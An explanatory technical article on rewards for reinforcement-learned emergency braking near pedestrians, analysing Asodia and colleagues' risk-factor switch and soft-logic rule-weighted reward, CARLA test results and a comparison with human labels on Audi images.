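# Logic-weighted rewards for pedestrian safety in reinforcement-learned driving

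## How reward trains a driving policy, and where written rules can enter

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, a formula scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that later actions score higher. In driving, the program is called a policy, and it maps what the car observes to an action such as braking. The formula, called the reward function, nearly always adds up scores for conflicting aims, especially safety and speed. A logic-weighted reward uses written rules about the scene, such as "if a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, prioritise safety", to set the weight of each aim, and the policy is trained with those weights.

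A sensible driver approaching a crossing at 50 km/h slows down if a parked van hides half of it, because somebody may be about to step out, even though usually nobody is. On the next street, with no crossing and nobody about, the same driver returns to 50 km/h because driving slowly there protects no one. Most driving rewards use the same balance between safety and speed on both streets. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, used a reward whose safety and speed weights come from rules to train an emergency-braking policy on a simulated version of the first street.

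### The learning problem

At each short time step $t$, the policy receives a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next state. For Asodia and colleagues, the state is a greyscale dashboard image of 224 by 224 pixels. The action is a single number between −1 and 1 that covers brake and throttle, so the policy controls speed but not steering. The image gives only partial information about the street, since it doesn't show a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

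The usual notation for the policy is $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of each action given the state. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete drive):

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a penalty three seconds away keeps about 74 per cent of its size, and one ten seconds away keeps about 37 per cent.

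*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the training algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It clips the benefit of each change, which removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data.

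A policy learning to drive by trial and error makes mistakes, so it can't be trained around real people. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) gave this reason in *CARLA* for building the simulator now used in much of the research, because a child running into the road is too dangerous to stage. CARLA is open-source software built on a commercial game engine. It renders streets, weather, cars and pedestrians, accepts steering, throttle and brake commands, and returns camera images and the exact position of everyone in the scene.

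In the simulator's original version, pedestrians follow a map that favours sidewalks and marked crossings but lets them cross anywhere. They also try to avoid vehicles, so the collision count misses a policy's mistake when a pedestrian dodges the car. If a car hits a pedestrian, the simulator deletes that pedestrian and adds another somewhere else. Researchers can script other behaviour and choose among ten official towns, but Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that most of the roughly 100 studies they surveyed use only a few of the towns, particularly the simple first two.

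### One set of weights for every street

The common form of a driving reward is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = w_{\text{safety}}\, g_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{speed}}\, g_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{comfort}}\, g_{\text{comfort}}$$

The safety term $g_{\text{safety}}$ typically penalises collisions, and often also driving fast near a person. The speed term rewards progress, and the comfort term penalises harsh braking or jerky control. Each reward weight $w$ sets how much its term counts.

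In most systems a person picks these numbers once. The reward in the original CARLA experiments gave one point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracted points for collision damage, driving on the sidewalk and straying into the opposite lane. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) still uses fixed coefficients. It describes two PPO policies with identical networks but different rewards, with a collision coefficient of 0.5 in the simple reward and 3.0 in the complex one. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Probably nobody thinks hitting a pedestrian and leaving the road are equally bad, but it is easy to imply this unintentionally when choosing a list of fixed penalties.

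The choice of reward affects what a driving policy learns to attend to. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares policies that share an architecture and training data and differ only in their reward. The share of the network's attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between the minimal and the complete reward.

A toy calculation shows why no fixed balance suits both streets. Let the speed term be $v$, the car's speed in metres per second, and the safety term $-v^2$. The reward at each moment is then highest at

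$$v^* = \frac{w_{\text{speed}}}{2\,w_{\text{safety}}}$$

The ratio of the weights has to be 28 for the car to drive at 14 m/s (50 km/h) on the empty road, and 8 for it to drive at a careful 4 m/s beside the van. A ratio of 18, midway between the two, gives 9 m/s (about 32 km/h) on both streets, which is too fast for the hidden crossing and needlessly slow for the empty road.

Trained policies can fail by being too cautious or too reckless. One baseline in *DriveMind* (2025) uses a reward that contains only a collision penalty. Standing still maximizes that reward, and PPO settled on policies that barely move. Another baseline, with large safety penalties and a smoothness term, produced comfortable but often over-cautious driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the opposite failure, drawn from earlier work by Knox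 and colleagues. An obstacle blocks the road, the policy loses points for each second it waits, and it may score higher by crashing. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.2 per step for waiting indefinitely adds up to about 20, while a one-off collision penalty might be 10.

The toy example is unfair in one respect. Many safety terms already depend on the distance to the nearest road user, so they take effect only when somebody is close, and a designer could write another term for hidden crossings. Changing a term's weight with context is mathematically equivalent to building that context into the term and keeping the weight fixed, so rules don't expand what a reward can express. They do make the context easier to read. A reader can look at "if a vehicle hides the crosswalk, prioritise safety" and disagree with it, which is difficult with a coefficient of 0.0025. Abouelazm and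 colleagues complain that designers have no intuitive guidelines for tuning weights by hand, and that the best weights may change with the manoeuvre. A rule at least records what the designer thought should change, and when.

### Predicates, rules and degrees of truth

Rules are built from predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false of particular things. For example, Pedestrian(P) means "P is a pedestrian", OnCrosswalk(P) means "P is on the crosswalk", and Occludes(Y, A) means "Y hides A". An if-then rule combines several predicates, as in "if X is a vehicle, P is a pedestrian and P is on the crosswalk, then prioritise safety for X". Logicians call the conditions the body of the rule and the conclusion its head. In classical logic, the head follows only when every condition in the body holds.

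The predicates usually come from semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. A program groups neighbouring pedestrian pixels into one person, then checks the labels around that person's feet. If they include crosswalk, OnCrosswalk(P) is true. A real car has to get its labels from a trained network, but CARLA can supply perfect ones because it renders the scene, so a researcher can separate mistakes in the rules from mistakes in the vision.

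That dependence can be severe. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a conventional system that used hand-written rules to plan the route from segmented images. It completed 98 per cent of drives down a straight, empty street under training conditions, but 50 per cent in a new town with new weather. They traced the drop to systematic vision failures that left no usable road for planning. Rules are also limited by their vocabulary. If no predicate distinguishes a child from an adult, no rule can require extra care around children, however good the labels are.

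Vision networks output probabilities, and rounding these to true or false discards information. If the probability of a pedestrian went from 51 per cent in one frame to 49 per cent in the next, a rule that depended on it would switch from on to off. A soft truth value is a number from 0 to 1 for how far a predicate or rule holds. It avoids the jump because a weight that depends on it can change gradually. Asodia and colleagues set each object's value to the average probability that their segmentation network assigns to its pixels.

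A truth value of 0.6 for OnCrosswalk(P) could mean either that the network's detection of a person is uncertain or that a clearly visible person has one foot on the crosswalk, and a driver would treat those two cases differently. If the safety weight rises with the truth value, a pedestrian blurred by rain also adds less to the weight than one in clear sunshine, although most people would want a car to slow down more when visibility is poor.

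### Four jobs for a rule, and what remains to learn

A designer can use a written rule, such as one requiring a car to yield to a pedestrian on the crosswalk, to set the weights in the reward. Whenever the rule's condition holds, safety counts for more or speed for less. The rule doesn't specify an action, so the policy learns through training how to respond and may brake early, coast or stop. The soft-logic reward of Asodia and colleagues works this way.

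The reward can use the same rule to score compliance by including a term for how well the car yielded. This term could be a fixed penalty for driving through or a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The rule must then be more exact. Besides detecting a person on the crosswalk, it has to define what counts as yielding, from which moment, and for how long.

Ranking objectives removes the need for weights. The learner compares options on the most important objective first, and only then on the next. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a system with four ranked goals (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, in that order), and recommend rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a priority order. Under a ranking, no amount of saved time can make up for violating a higher goal. But a strict order cannot treat two goals as equally important, and the four-goal system also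 needed a hand-tuned threshold for every goal.

Finally, the rule can serve as an action filter, which checks the policy's chosen action and stops the car from accelerating into an occupied crosswalk, whatever the policy learned. Asodia and colleagues observe that most earlier work used symbolic rules as such filters or as constraints on the system's architecture, and seldom to shape the reward.

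A reward is computed only during training, whereas a filter checks actions while the car drives. A rule in the reward therefore affects driving only as far as the policy learned it. If training included no crossing hidden by a bus, the rule about hidden crossings will not correct the car when it meets one. A filter can veto an unsafe action there, but only if the car's vision system makes the rule's predicates true at the right moment and somebody wrote a rule for that situation.

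These systems also differ in what they learn. All of them learn the policy. Some learn the weights too, or the entire reward, through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recordings of expert drivers to a formula that would explain their behaviour. Abouelazm and colleagues note that this takes heavy computation and a diverse set of recordings. A system could also learn the rules themselves from examples. Asodia and colleagues' system learns only the policy and the perception networks, which turn camera images into labels and features. People wrote the rules and set the coefficients by hand. If the policy slows down for a hidden crossing, the idea that hidden crossings deserve caution came from the person who wrote the rule, and the experiment tests whether the policy can learn it.

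### What the tests count

Average reward, though widely used, is nearly useless for comparing two reward functions, because each policy is scored by the function used to train it. The comparison requires measures independent of both functions. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 such measures in their survey, and a handful provide most of the evidence about pedestrians.

The collision rate is the share of test episodes that contain a collision. It does not record what the car hit or how fast, so a nudge at walking pace counts the same as a fatal impact. It can also make a policy that cannot drive look safe. In the unfamiliar town of the original CARLA tests, the reinforcement-learned policy covered 2.55 km between collisions with pedestrians, against 1.40 km for the rule-based system and 1.88 km for one that imitated human drivers. However, it reached its destination in only 2 per cent of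 episodes, compared with 24 and 38 per cent respectively for the other two. The rate is also imprecise when estimated from few episodes. Asodia and colleagues ran 100 episodes per setting, and one collision in 100 is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate between almost zero and about 5 per cent.

The timeout rate is the share of episodes in which the car neither crashed nor arrived within the time limit. A high rate suggests a policy that freezes, but the rate does not distinguish a car stuck at an empty crossing from one that waited properly for a long stream of people. It also depends on the time limit. Delavari and colleagues mention limits from 8 seconds for an intersection to 300 seconds for a route.

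Asodia and colleagues seem to use "stopping distance" to mean the gap left in front of the stationary car, rather than the distance a car needs to halt, as in a driving manual. They report averages of a few metres, treat short distances as a sign of late reactions, and read the longest as excessive caution. A larger gap is therefore better up to a point, but nobody has established where that point is. The average can also look safe even if the car stops with only centimetres to spare in a few episodes.

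Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their present speed and course. For a car closing on a stationary person, it is distance divided by speed, so 20 metres at 10 m/s gives two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer it to the distance between road users because a small value marks a situation that demands an immediate response. But the assumption of constant motion fits pedestrians poorly. Someone waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they step out, and the measure then drops without warning from infinity to a second or so.

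Asodia and colleagues define a near miss as a time to collision below two seconds. The threshold is the same at every speed, so a car moving at 1 m/s towards someone 1.5 metres away counts as a near miss, while a car doing 14 m/s with 29 metres left does not.

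## A reward that switches between safety and speed

Carmakers and researchers have recorded many hours of driving on real streets, including camera images, speeds and accelerations. A policy could learn from these recordings without a simulator, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every moment, and the recordings contain none. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) proposed computing the missing rewards from the images. The method adds up signs of danger in each image, and when the total is high enough, it turns the safety part of the reward on and the speed part off. The same group later built the soft-logic reward, partly to replace this risk-factor switch.

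### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, written $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$. The policy never drives during training, so it can't explore by trying new actions. According to *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), the primary challenge of offline learning is to learn a robust policy without this exploration.

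If every driver in the recordings braked for pedestrians at a certain crossing, the data contain no example of accelerating there, and the algorithm may wrongly estimate that accelerating would have scored well. An online learner would try it, crash in the simulator and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't, so offline algorithms keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't contain, while implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values from recorded actions only. Behaviour proximal policy optimisation (BPPO) first imitates the recorded drivers and then improves on them in small, clipped steps like those of PPO.

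The obvious alternative is plain imitation, which needs no rewards. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) reports that CQL, trained on a large set of real driving recordings from Waymo, learned a more robust and successful policy than the best imitation baseline. But CQL can only improve on the recorded drivers if the rewards separate their good decisions from their bad ones.

### The three parts of the reward

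Asodia and colleagues adapted their formulas from Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, who built a speed controller for a partly hidden crosswalk and tested it in an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Leaving out the switch for a moment, the three parts are

$$g_{\text{safety}} = -\frac{\zeta\, v_t^2}{d_t+\epsilon} - \eta\, k_t$$

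$$g_{\text{speed}} = \mu\, v_t$$

$$g_{\text{smooth}} = -\xi\,(v_t - v_{t+1})^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the car's speed and $d_t$ is its distance to the pedestrian. The designer chooses the positive constants $\zeta$, $\eta$, $\mu$ and $\xi$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The number $k_t$ is 1 in a collision, when the distance is zero, and 0 otherwise, so a collision lowers the reward by an extra $\eta$ points.

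The safety penalty uses the ratio of squared speed to distance, so it is roughly proportional to how hard the car would have to brake to stop short of the pedestrian. A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$ to stop within a distance $d$. With 20 metres left, a car travelling at 10 m/s would need 2.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. At 20 m/s it would need 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

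The smoothness part penalises braking and accelerating alike. If a car stops from speed $v$ in $n$ equal steps, the penalties add up to $\xi v^2/n$, so stopping over four seconds incurs half the total penalty of stopping over two. This favours braking early, provided the policy can predict early that the car will have to stop.

The switch is a number $c_t$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$r_t = c_t\, g_{\text{safety}} + (1-c_t)\, g_{\text{speed}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

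The collision penalty sits inside the safety part, so it also counts only while the switch is on.

In recorded data, the speed and acceleration come from the car's own sensors. The distance to the pedestrian is harder to get, and Asodia and colleagues estimate it from the image with the pinhole formula $D = Hf/h$, where $H$ is the person's real height, $f$ the camera's focal length and $h$ the person's height in the image. If a van hides someone's lower half, $h$ halves, the estimated distance doubles, and the safety penalty falls by about half. The method also overestimates the distance to children if it assumes an adult's height for everyone. With an assumed height of 1.7 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall standing 13 metres away would be estimated to be about 20 metres away.

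### Three risk factors and a threshold

Asodia and colleagues compute $c_t$ from three risk factors, all of which come from the semantic segmentation of the camera image.

The pedestrian factor is 1 if a person is on the road and low if they are on the sidewalk. To decide which, the method counts how many of ten neighbouring pixels along the border of the detected person are labelled road and how many are labelled sidewalk, then takes the more common label. If several people are in view, the one at highest risk sets the factor.

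The crossing factor is 0.5 if vehicles hide part of a zebra crossing and low if the crossing is clear. The method treats a crossing as hidden if the image contains a zebra crossing and a significant number of vehicle pixels. This test is crude, because a queue in the opposite lane could raise the estimated risk without blocking the view.

The history factor is meant for a pedestrian who was visible and then disappeared, perhaps behind a van. A ten-cell memory records whether each of the last ten images contained a pedestrian (1) or not (0). At each step, the new observation enters the first cell and the older ones shift by one. If the first cell holds 0 and the second holds 1, a pedestrian has just disappeared, and the factor takes a medium value.

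This rule uses only two of the ten cells. One step after the pedestrian disappears, both cells hold 0 and the warning ends, although the person is still behind the van. At ten steps a second, the warning lasts a tenth of a second. The cells also record only whether anybody is visible, so one person vanishing from a crowd doesn't trigger the factor. This memory therefore contributes little when pedestrians are hidden on busy streets, which is where a memory would help most.

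The method sums the three factors into a total $F$ and passes it through a scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Asodia and colleagues treat the result as the probability that the car should put safety first. If this probability exceeds 0.75, $c_t$ is 1; otherwise it is 0. Because the curve always rises, this is the same as comparing $F$ with a fixed cut-off. The probability reflects how dangerous the scene is, but the reward uses only whether it exceeds 0.75.

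### One scene on either side of the threshold

Asodia and colleagues don't give the scaling of the sigmoid or the constants of the reward, so a worked example needs assumed values. Let the probability be

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5(F-0.5)}}$$

and let $\mu = 0.2$ and $\zeta = 1$, which give rewards in about the range that they report. A car drives at a steady 10 m/s towards a zebra crossing. A van hides part of the crossing, and a pedestrian stands on the kerb 20 metres ahead. The crossing factor is 0.5. If "low" means 0.2 for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the total is 0.7 and $P$ is 0.73. The switch stays off, and the car earns $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points for its speed.

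If the designer had set "low" to 0.25 instead, the total would be 0.75 and $P$ would rise to 0.78, turning the switch on. The car would then lose $10^2/20 = 5$ points at the same speed on the same street, so a change of 0.05 in one risk factor would move the reward by 7 points. If the reward had weighted safety directly by $P$ and speed by $1-P$, it would have fallen from about −3.1 to −3.4.

A change in the image can cause the same jump. If four of the ten pixels around the pedestrian are road and six are sidewalk, the person counts as standing on the sidewalk. If two of the sidewalk pixels change to road, the pedestrian factor rises from 0.2 to 1. If the pedestrian walks behind the van and the history factor rises to 0.5, the switch comes on for one step, then goes off because the memory no longer registers the disappearance. During that step, the safety formula also has no distance to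 use, since the pinhole method can't measure the distance to a person who isn't in the image.

The incentives on each side of the jump matter more than the jump itself. The reward is highest at full speed while the switch is off and at a standstill while it is on. It is never highest at a careful 4 m/s, the speed at which a sensible driver would pass the van. The policy could still learn to pass at that speed, because slowing down early avoids large penalties if a pedestrian steps out. But it would have to learn this from those later penalties, since the immediate reward is still higher for driving faster. In their soft-logic paper, Asodia and colleagues criticise adaptive rewards that let one value dominate at a time, and argue that hard switching can make driving brittle in complex situations.

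### What the offline policies did in the simulator

Asodia and colleagues tested the labels in CARLA, a driving simulator, in scenes where a vehicle hides a pedestrian who then crosses the road. They trained one BPPO policy on rewards that their method generated from images and sensors, and another on rewards taken from the simulator itself. The online comparison was an ordinary PPO policy that learned by driving in CARLA. Each policy drove 100 episodes in every setting. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, first with the pedestrian partly hidden and then fully hidden.

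| Pedestrian traffic | Online PPO | BPPO, simulator rewards | BPPO, generated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Medium | 5 / 11 | 4 / 7 | 4 / 5 |
| High | 11 / 15 | 8 / 7 | 6 / 8 |

The two low-traffic figures for generated rewards were probably swapped, since the success rates beside them are 99 and 98 per cent. Asodia and colleagues report that this policy had the lowest collision rates throughout, but the rates were lower for online PPO in low traffic and slightly lower for the simulator rewards in high traffic with the pedestrian fully hidden.

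Across medium and high traffic together, online PPO had 42 collisions in 400 episodes, compared with 23 for BPPO with generated rewards and 26 with simulator rewards. Luck in the test episodes would seldom produce a difference as large as that between 42 and 23, though retraining the policies might change it. The difference between 23 and 26 could easily be due to chance. The generated rewards therefore seem to have worked about as well as the simulator's own, despite noisy sensors and estimated distances. In high traffic, they also left more space in front of the stopped car, averaging a little over 4 metres compared with about 3 for the simulator rewards.

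A revision of the paper in January 2026 extended the tests to CQL and IQL, and added comparisons with a simpler baseline for using unlabelled data and a method based on a vision-language model. Every offline algorithm produced what Asodia and colleagues call a meaningful policy, and success again fell as pedestrian traffic grew. They attribute the difficulty in dense traffic to the single forward camera and the limited use of past images. None of these tests compares the switching reward with the same three reward parts at fixed weights, so they don't isolate the effect of the switching.

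In one recorded drive in high traffic, all three policies kept a high speed until about ten seconds in, then braked sharply. For the BPPO policy with generated rewards, the risk factors stayed minimal for the first eight seconds. Then the camera detected the hidden crossing and a pedestrian on the road at the same time, which raised the total risk to 1.5 and turned the switch on. The car stopped and waited until the people had gone, whereas the online PPO policy pressed the throttle while pedestrians were still at the crossing. The BPPO policy handled the emergency braking competently, but it didn't slow down for the van before anybody appeared, as a cautious driver would.

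### Labels on real images from Audi

The simulator tests still relied on simulated images, which offline learning was supposed to make unnecessary. To run a check on real images, Asodia and colleagues took 1,315 samples from the Audi Autonomous Driving Dataset, mostly of pedestrian crossings. One person labelled each sample safe or unsafe, and the team computed a second set of rewards using those labels instead of the automatic switch.

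The annotator and the method marked similar numbers of samples as unsafe, 318 and 341 respectively, but mostly not the same ones. The method marked only 28.9 per cent of the annotator's 318 unsafe samples as unsafe. It also flagged 235 of the 997 samples that the annotator called safe (23.6 per cent). Most rewards in both sets lie between 0 and 2, and Asodia and colleagues describe the disparity between the sets as moderate.

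The method was only slightly more likely to flag an image the annotator considered dangerous than one they considered safe. It agreed with the annotator on about 65 per cent of all samples, while a program that labelled every image safe would have agreed on 76 per cent. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because subtracting the 235 disputed samples from the 341 flagged ones leaves 106 agreements, or 33 per cent of the 318, but using that figure would barely change the result.

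Some of the disagreements were the annotator's mistakes. In one image, the car is stopped in traffic while a pedestrian, almost completely hidden by a road sign, crosses the road. The annotator marked the image safe, but the method flagged it. Asodia and colleagues present this as the most interesting finding, and it is an advantage of checking every pixel. But they don't count how many of the 235 disputed flags were hazards the annotator had missed, and a method that flagged a quarter of the images at random would also catch some of these.

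The opposite error is more worrying. In another image, the method labelled the scene safe even though a clearly visible pedestrian was crossing in front of traffic. Asodia and colleagues suspect that the road markings under the person's feet caused the error, because the segmentation has separate classes for road and markings, and the pedestrian factor checks for road. They also note that the factor doesn't account for a pedestrian's direction or speed. When the method misses a pedestrian this way, the switch stays off and the car is rewarded for speed. If the annotator was right about the 318 unsafe samples, this would happen in about 70 per cent of them.

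The policy would have trouble correcting such mistakes because it depends on the same segmentation. Asodia and colleagues use the labels to amplify the image features of pedestrians, zebra crossings and vehicles, with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, before passing the features to the policy. If the segmentation network misses a person, the reward is calculated as if the scene were safer, and that person gets no extra emphasis in the policy's input.

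Agreement with human labels shows whether the switch comes on in the images where a person would want it to. One annotator is too few to judge this, as Asodia and colleagues acknowledge, because people differ in what they consider safe, and a pedestrian may judge a scene differently from a driver. Agreement also counts every image equally. Missing a pedestrian while the car stands in a queue has little effect on the reward, but the same mistake at 50 km/h could teach the policy to keep going. Even perfect agreement wouldn't determine how the car drives, because the training algorithm and the constants in the formula also shape the policy.

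Asodia and colleagues did not train a policy on the Audi labels. They say that training one and testing it on real roads would often require more resources than is practical. Offline policy evaluation, which estimates from recordings how well an untested policy would drive, would require fewer resources, but they describe it as a persistent problem on which researchers have made minimal progress.

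## How soft logic turns a street scene into reward weights

The risk-factor switch rewards either safety or speed at any moment, never a mixture. In their soft-logic paper, Asodia and colleagues kept the same three reward parts but gave safety and speed separate weights, so both can count at once:

$$r_t = w_{\text{safety}}\, g_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{speed}}\, g_{\text{speed}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

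The smoothness reward always has full weight, and six written rules set the weights of the other two rewards at every time step. The policy learns by driving in the CARLA simulator with PPO, so nobody has to label recordings.

### From pixels to predicates

The segmentation network gives every pixel 28 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each class. (The function that turns the network's raw scores into these probabilities is called softmax.) A routine from the scientific library SciPy groups touching pixels of one class into clusters, and each cluster becomes one entity, with the average probability of its pixels as its confidence:

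$$\hat\tau_c = \frac{1}{|R_c|}\sum_{p\in R_c}\sigma(p)$$

Here $R_c$ is the set of pixels in cluster $c$, $|R_c|$ is their number, and $\sigma(p)$ is the probability of the class at pixel $p$. Suppose a pedestrian covers 400 pixels. If the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the 300 inner pixels and 0.55 to the 100 pixels along the blurred outline, the confidence is 0.85. Distant people and small children have more outline for their size, so they would tend to score lower than a nearby adult. Two people who touch in the image become one entity.

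A cut-off must be applied before averaging, because the SciPy routine requires pixels already marked as pedestrian. If each pixel is assigned to its most likely class, a person the network scores as 45 per cent pedestrian and 55 per cent pole is not counted as a pedestrian in the rules at all, rather than as one with a confidence of 0.45.

The program computes the spatial predicates from geometry. It cuts the image into three equal vertical strips and labels each entity as left of the car, right of it, or in the centre, depending on which strip contains the entity's centre. It uses a window of 15 cells below and beside each pedestrian to determine whether they stand on the road, a crosswalk or the sidewalk, and whether a vehicle is next to them. One entity hides another if it is closer to the car along the same line of sight.

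These strips are parts of the image and don't correspond to lanes. With a 90-degree field of view, the centre strip is 20 metres wide at 30 metres from the camera, which covers the whole road and probably both sidewalks. At 5 metres, it is about 3.3 metres wide.

The program estimates the distance to the crosswalk with the pinhole formula. The car counts as "approaching" the crosswalk between 50 and 200 metres away, and as "at" it below 50 metres. At 14 m/s, a car covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, so "at" includes most of the stretch in which a driver would decide whether to brake.

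### Three rules for speed, three for safety

| Rule | Name in the paper | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | efficiency1 | The road has no crosswalk, and the car's lane is empty |
| Clear crosswalk, approaching | efficiency2 | The car is approaching a clear crosswalk |
| Clear crosswalk, near | efficiency3 | The car is at a clear crosswalk |
| Pedestrian ahead | safe1 | A pedestrian is on the road and in the centre strip |
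| Pedestrian on crosswalk | safe2 | A pedestrian is on a crosswalk |
| Hidden crosswalk | safe3 | A vehicle hides a crosswalk |

The hidden-crosswalk rule has three variants, for a vehicle in the left, centre or right strip. Since every vehicle is in one of these strips, the variants together mean "any vehicle hides the crosswalk". If several variants hold, the highest value counts.

The list of predicates includes Truck(X), but no rule uses it. The hidden-crosswalk rule requires Vehicle(Y), so a crosswalk hidden by a truck wouldn't trigger the rule unless the program also registers trucks as vehicles.

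The rules also don't cover every situation. When the car follows another vehicle down a street with no crosswalk and no pedestrian on the road ahead, the open-road rule fails because the lane isn't empty, and none of the safety rules holds either. Both weights are then zero, so only smoothness counts, and the policy gains nothing by going faster or slower. Only the pedestrian-ahead rule protects pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

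### How a rule gets its value

The rules run in an open-source reasoning engine that Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues introduced in *PyReason* (2023). PyReason stores entities and their relations as a graph and applies its rules repeatedly until nothing new follows. One pass is enough for the driving rules, because no rule's conclusion is a condition of another. Each statement has an interval of truth values, where [1, 1] means certainly true, [0, 0] certainly false, and [0, 1] unknown.

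Asodia and colleagues turn each confidence into an interval by going 5 per cent down and 5 per cent up, so 0.80 becomes [0.76, 0.84]. The interval of a rule with $n$ conditions is the average of their lower bounds and the average of their upper bounds, and the rule's confidence is the midpoint:

$$\tau_H^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^-, \qquad \tau_H^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i^+, \qquad \hat\tau_H = \frac{\tau_H^- + \tau_H^+}{2}$$

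The two weights are averages over the three rules of each group:

$$w_{\text{speed}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\,\hat\tau_{e_i}, \qquad w_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\beta_i\,\hat\tau_{s_i}$$

Here $\hat\tau_{e_i}$ and $\hat\tau_{s_i}$ are the confidences of the speed and safety rules. The designer sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ so that rules for unusual cases don't outweigh more critical ones. The coefficients matter as much as the rules do, but Asodia and colleagues don't publish them.

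If all the coefficients are 1, the formula favours safety. A single crosswalk can't be absent, far away and near at the same time, so only one speed rule can hold, and the speed weight can't exceed a third. All three safety rules can hold together, so the safety weight can reach 1.

### A van at a crossing, and then a pedestrian

This example reuses the scene from the risk-factor switch, with the van now on the right. The car is travelling at 10 m/s, the van hides part of the zebra crossing, and a pedestrian stands on the kerb 20 metres ahead. Using invented confidences, the car is a vehicle with confidence 1, the van is a vehicle with confidence 0.9, and the crossing is a crosswalk with confidence 0.8. Spatial predicates that hold have the value 1, every coefficient is 1, and "clear" means that no pedestrian is on the crosswalk.

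The hidden-crosswalk rule has five conditions: the car is a vehicle, the van is a vehicle, the crosswalk exists, the van is on the right, and the van hides the crosswalk. Their values average (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.94. The rule for a clear crosswalk nearby also holds because nobody is on the crossing. Its value is (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.95. Dividing each result by three gives a safety weight of 0.31 from the first rule and a speed weight of 0.32 from the second.

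When the pedestrian, whom the network detects with confidence 0.85, steps onto the crosswalk, the crosswalk is no longer clear, so the speed rule drops to zero. The pedestrian-on-crosswalk rule takes the value (1 + 0.85 + 1)/3 = 0.95. When the pedestrian reaches the centre strip and the window below them also contains road, the pedestrian-ahead rule also applies, with a value of (1 + 0.85 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.96.

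| | On the kerb | Steps out | In front of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear crosswalk, near | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Pedestrian on crosswalk | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hidden crosswalk | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Speed weight | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety weight | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

With the constants assumed earlier for the switch, driving at 10 m/s at this distance scores 2 for speed and −5 for safety. If the distance stays the same, the weighted reward is about −0.9 while the pedestrian waits on the kerb, −3.2 when they step out and −4.8 when they are in front of the car.

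The first column is the real improvement on the switch, under which the immediate reward was highest either at full speed or at a standstill. Here the reward at speed $v$ and distance $d$ is $0.2\,w_{\text{speed}}\,v - w_{\text{safety}}\,v^2/d$, which is highest at

$$v^* = 0.1\,d\,\frac{w_{\text{speed}}}{w_{\text{safety}}}$$

That is about 4 m/s with 40 metres left and 2 m/s with 20 metres left. The exact speeds depend on the assumed constants, but the reward now favours slowing gradually beside the van before anyone steps out.

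However, the safety weight only multiplies a penalty that depends on the distance to a pedestrian. If the street behind the van is empty, there is presumably no penalty, so raising the weight has no effect. The hidden-crosswalk rule therefore makes the policy cautious only through training episodes in which a pedestrian is behind the van, as is always the case in the simulated scenario. The weight also scales the collision penalty, so a collision with a safety weight of 0.31 would incur less than a third of the full penalty.

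### An average is a weak "and"

Classical logic requires every condition in a rule to hold. Soft logics usually keep this requirement by using a function whose result never exceeds the lowest value among the conditions. Aditya and colleagues list the minimum and the product among the options in PyReason, along with the average, which can exceed the lowest value. For the hidden-crosswalk rule above, the average is 0.94, the minimum is 0.80 and the product is 0.72.

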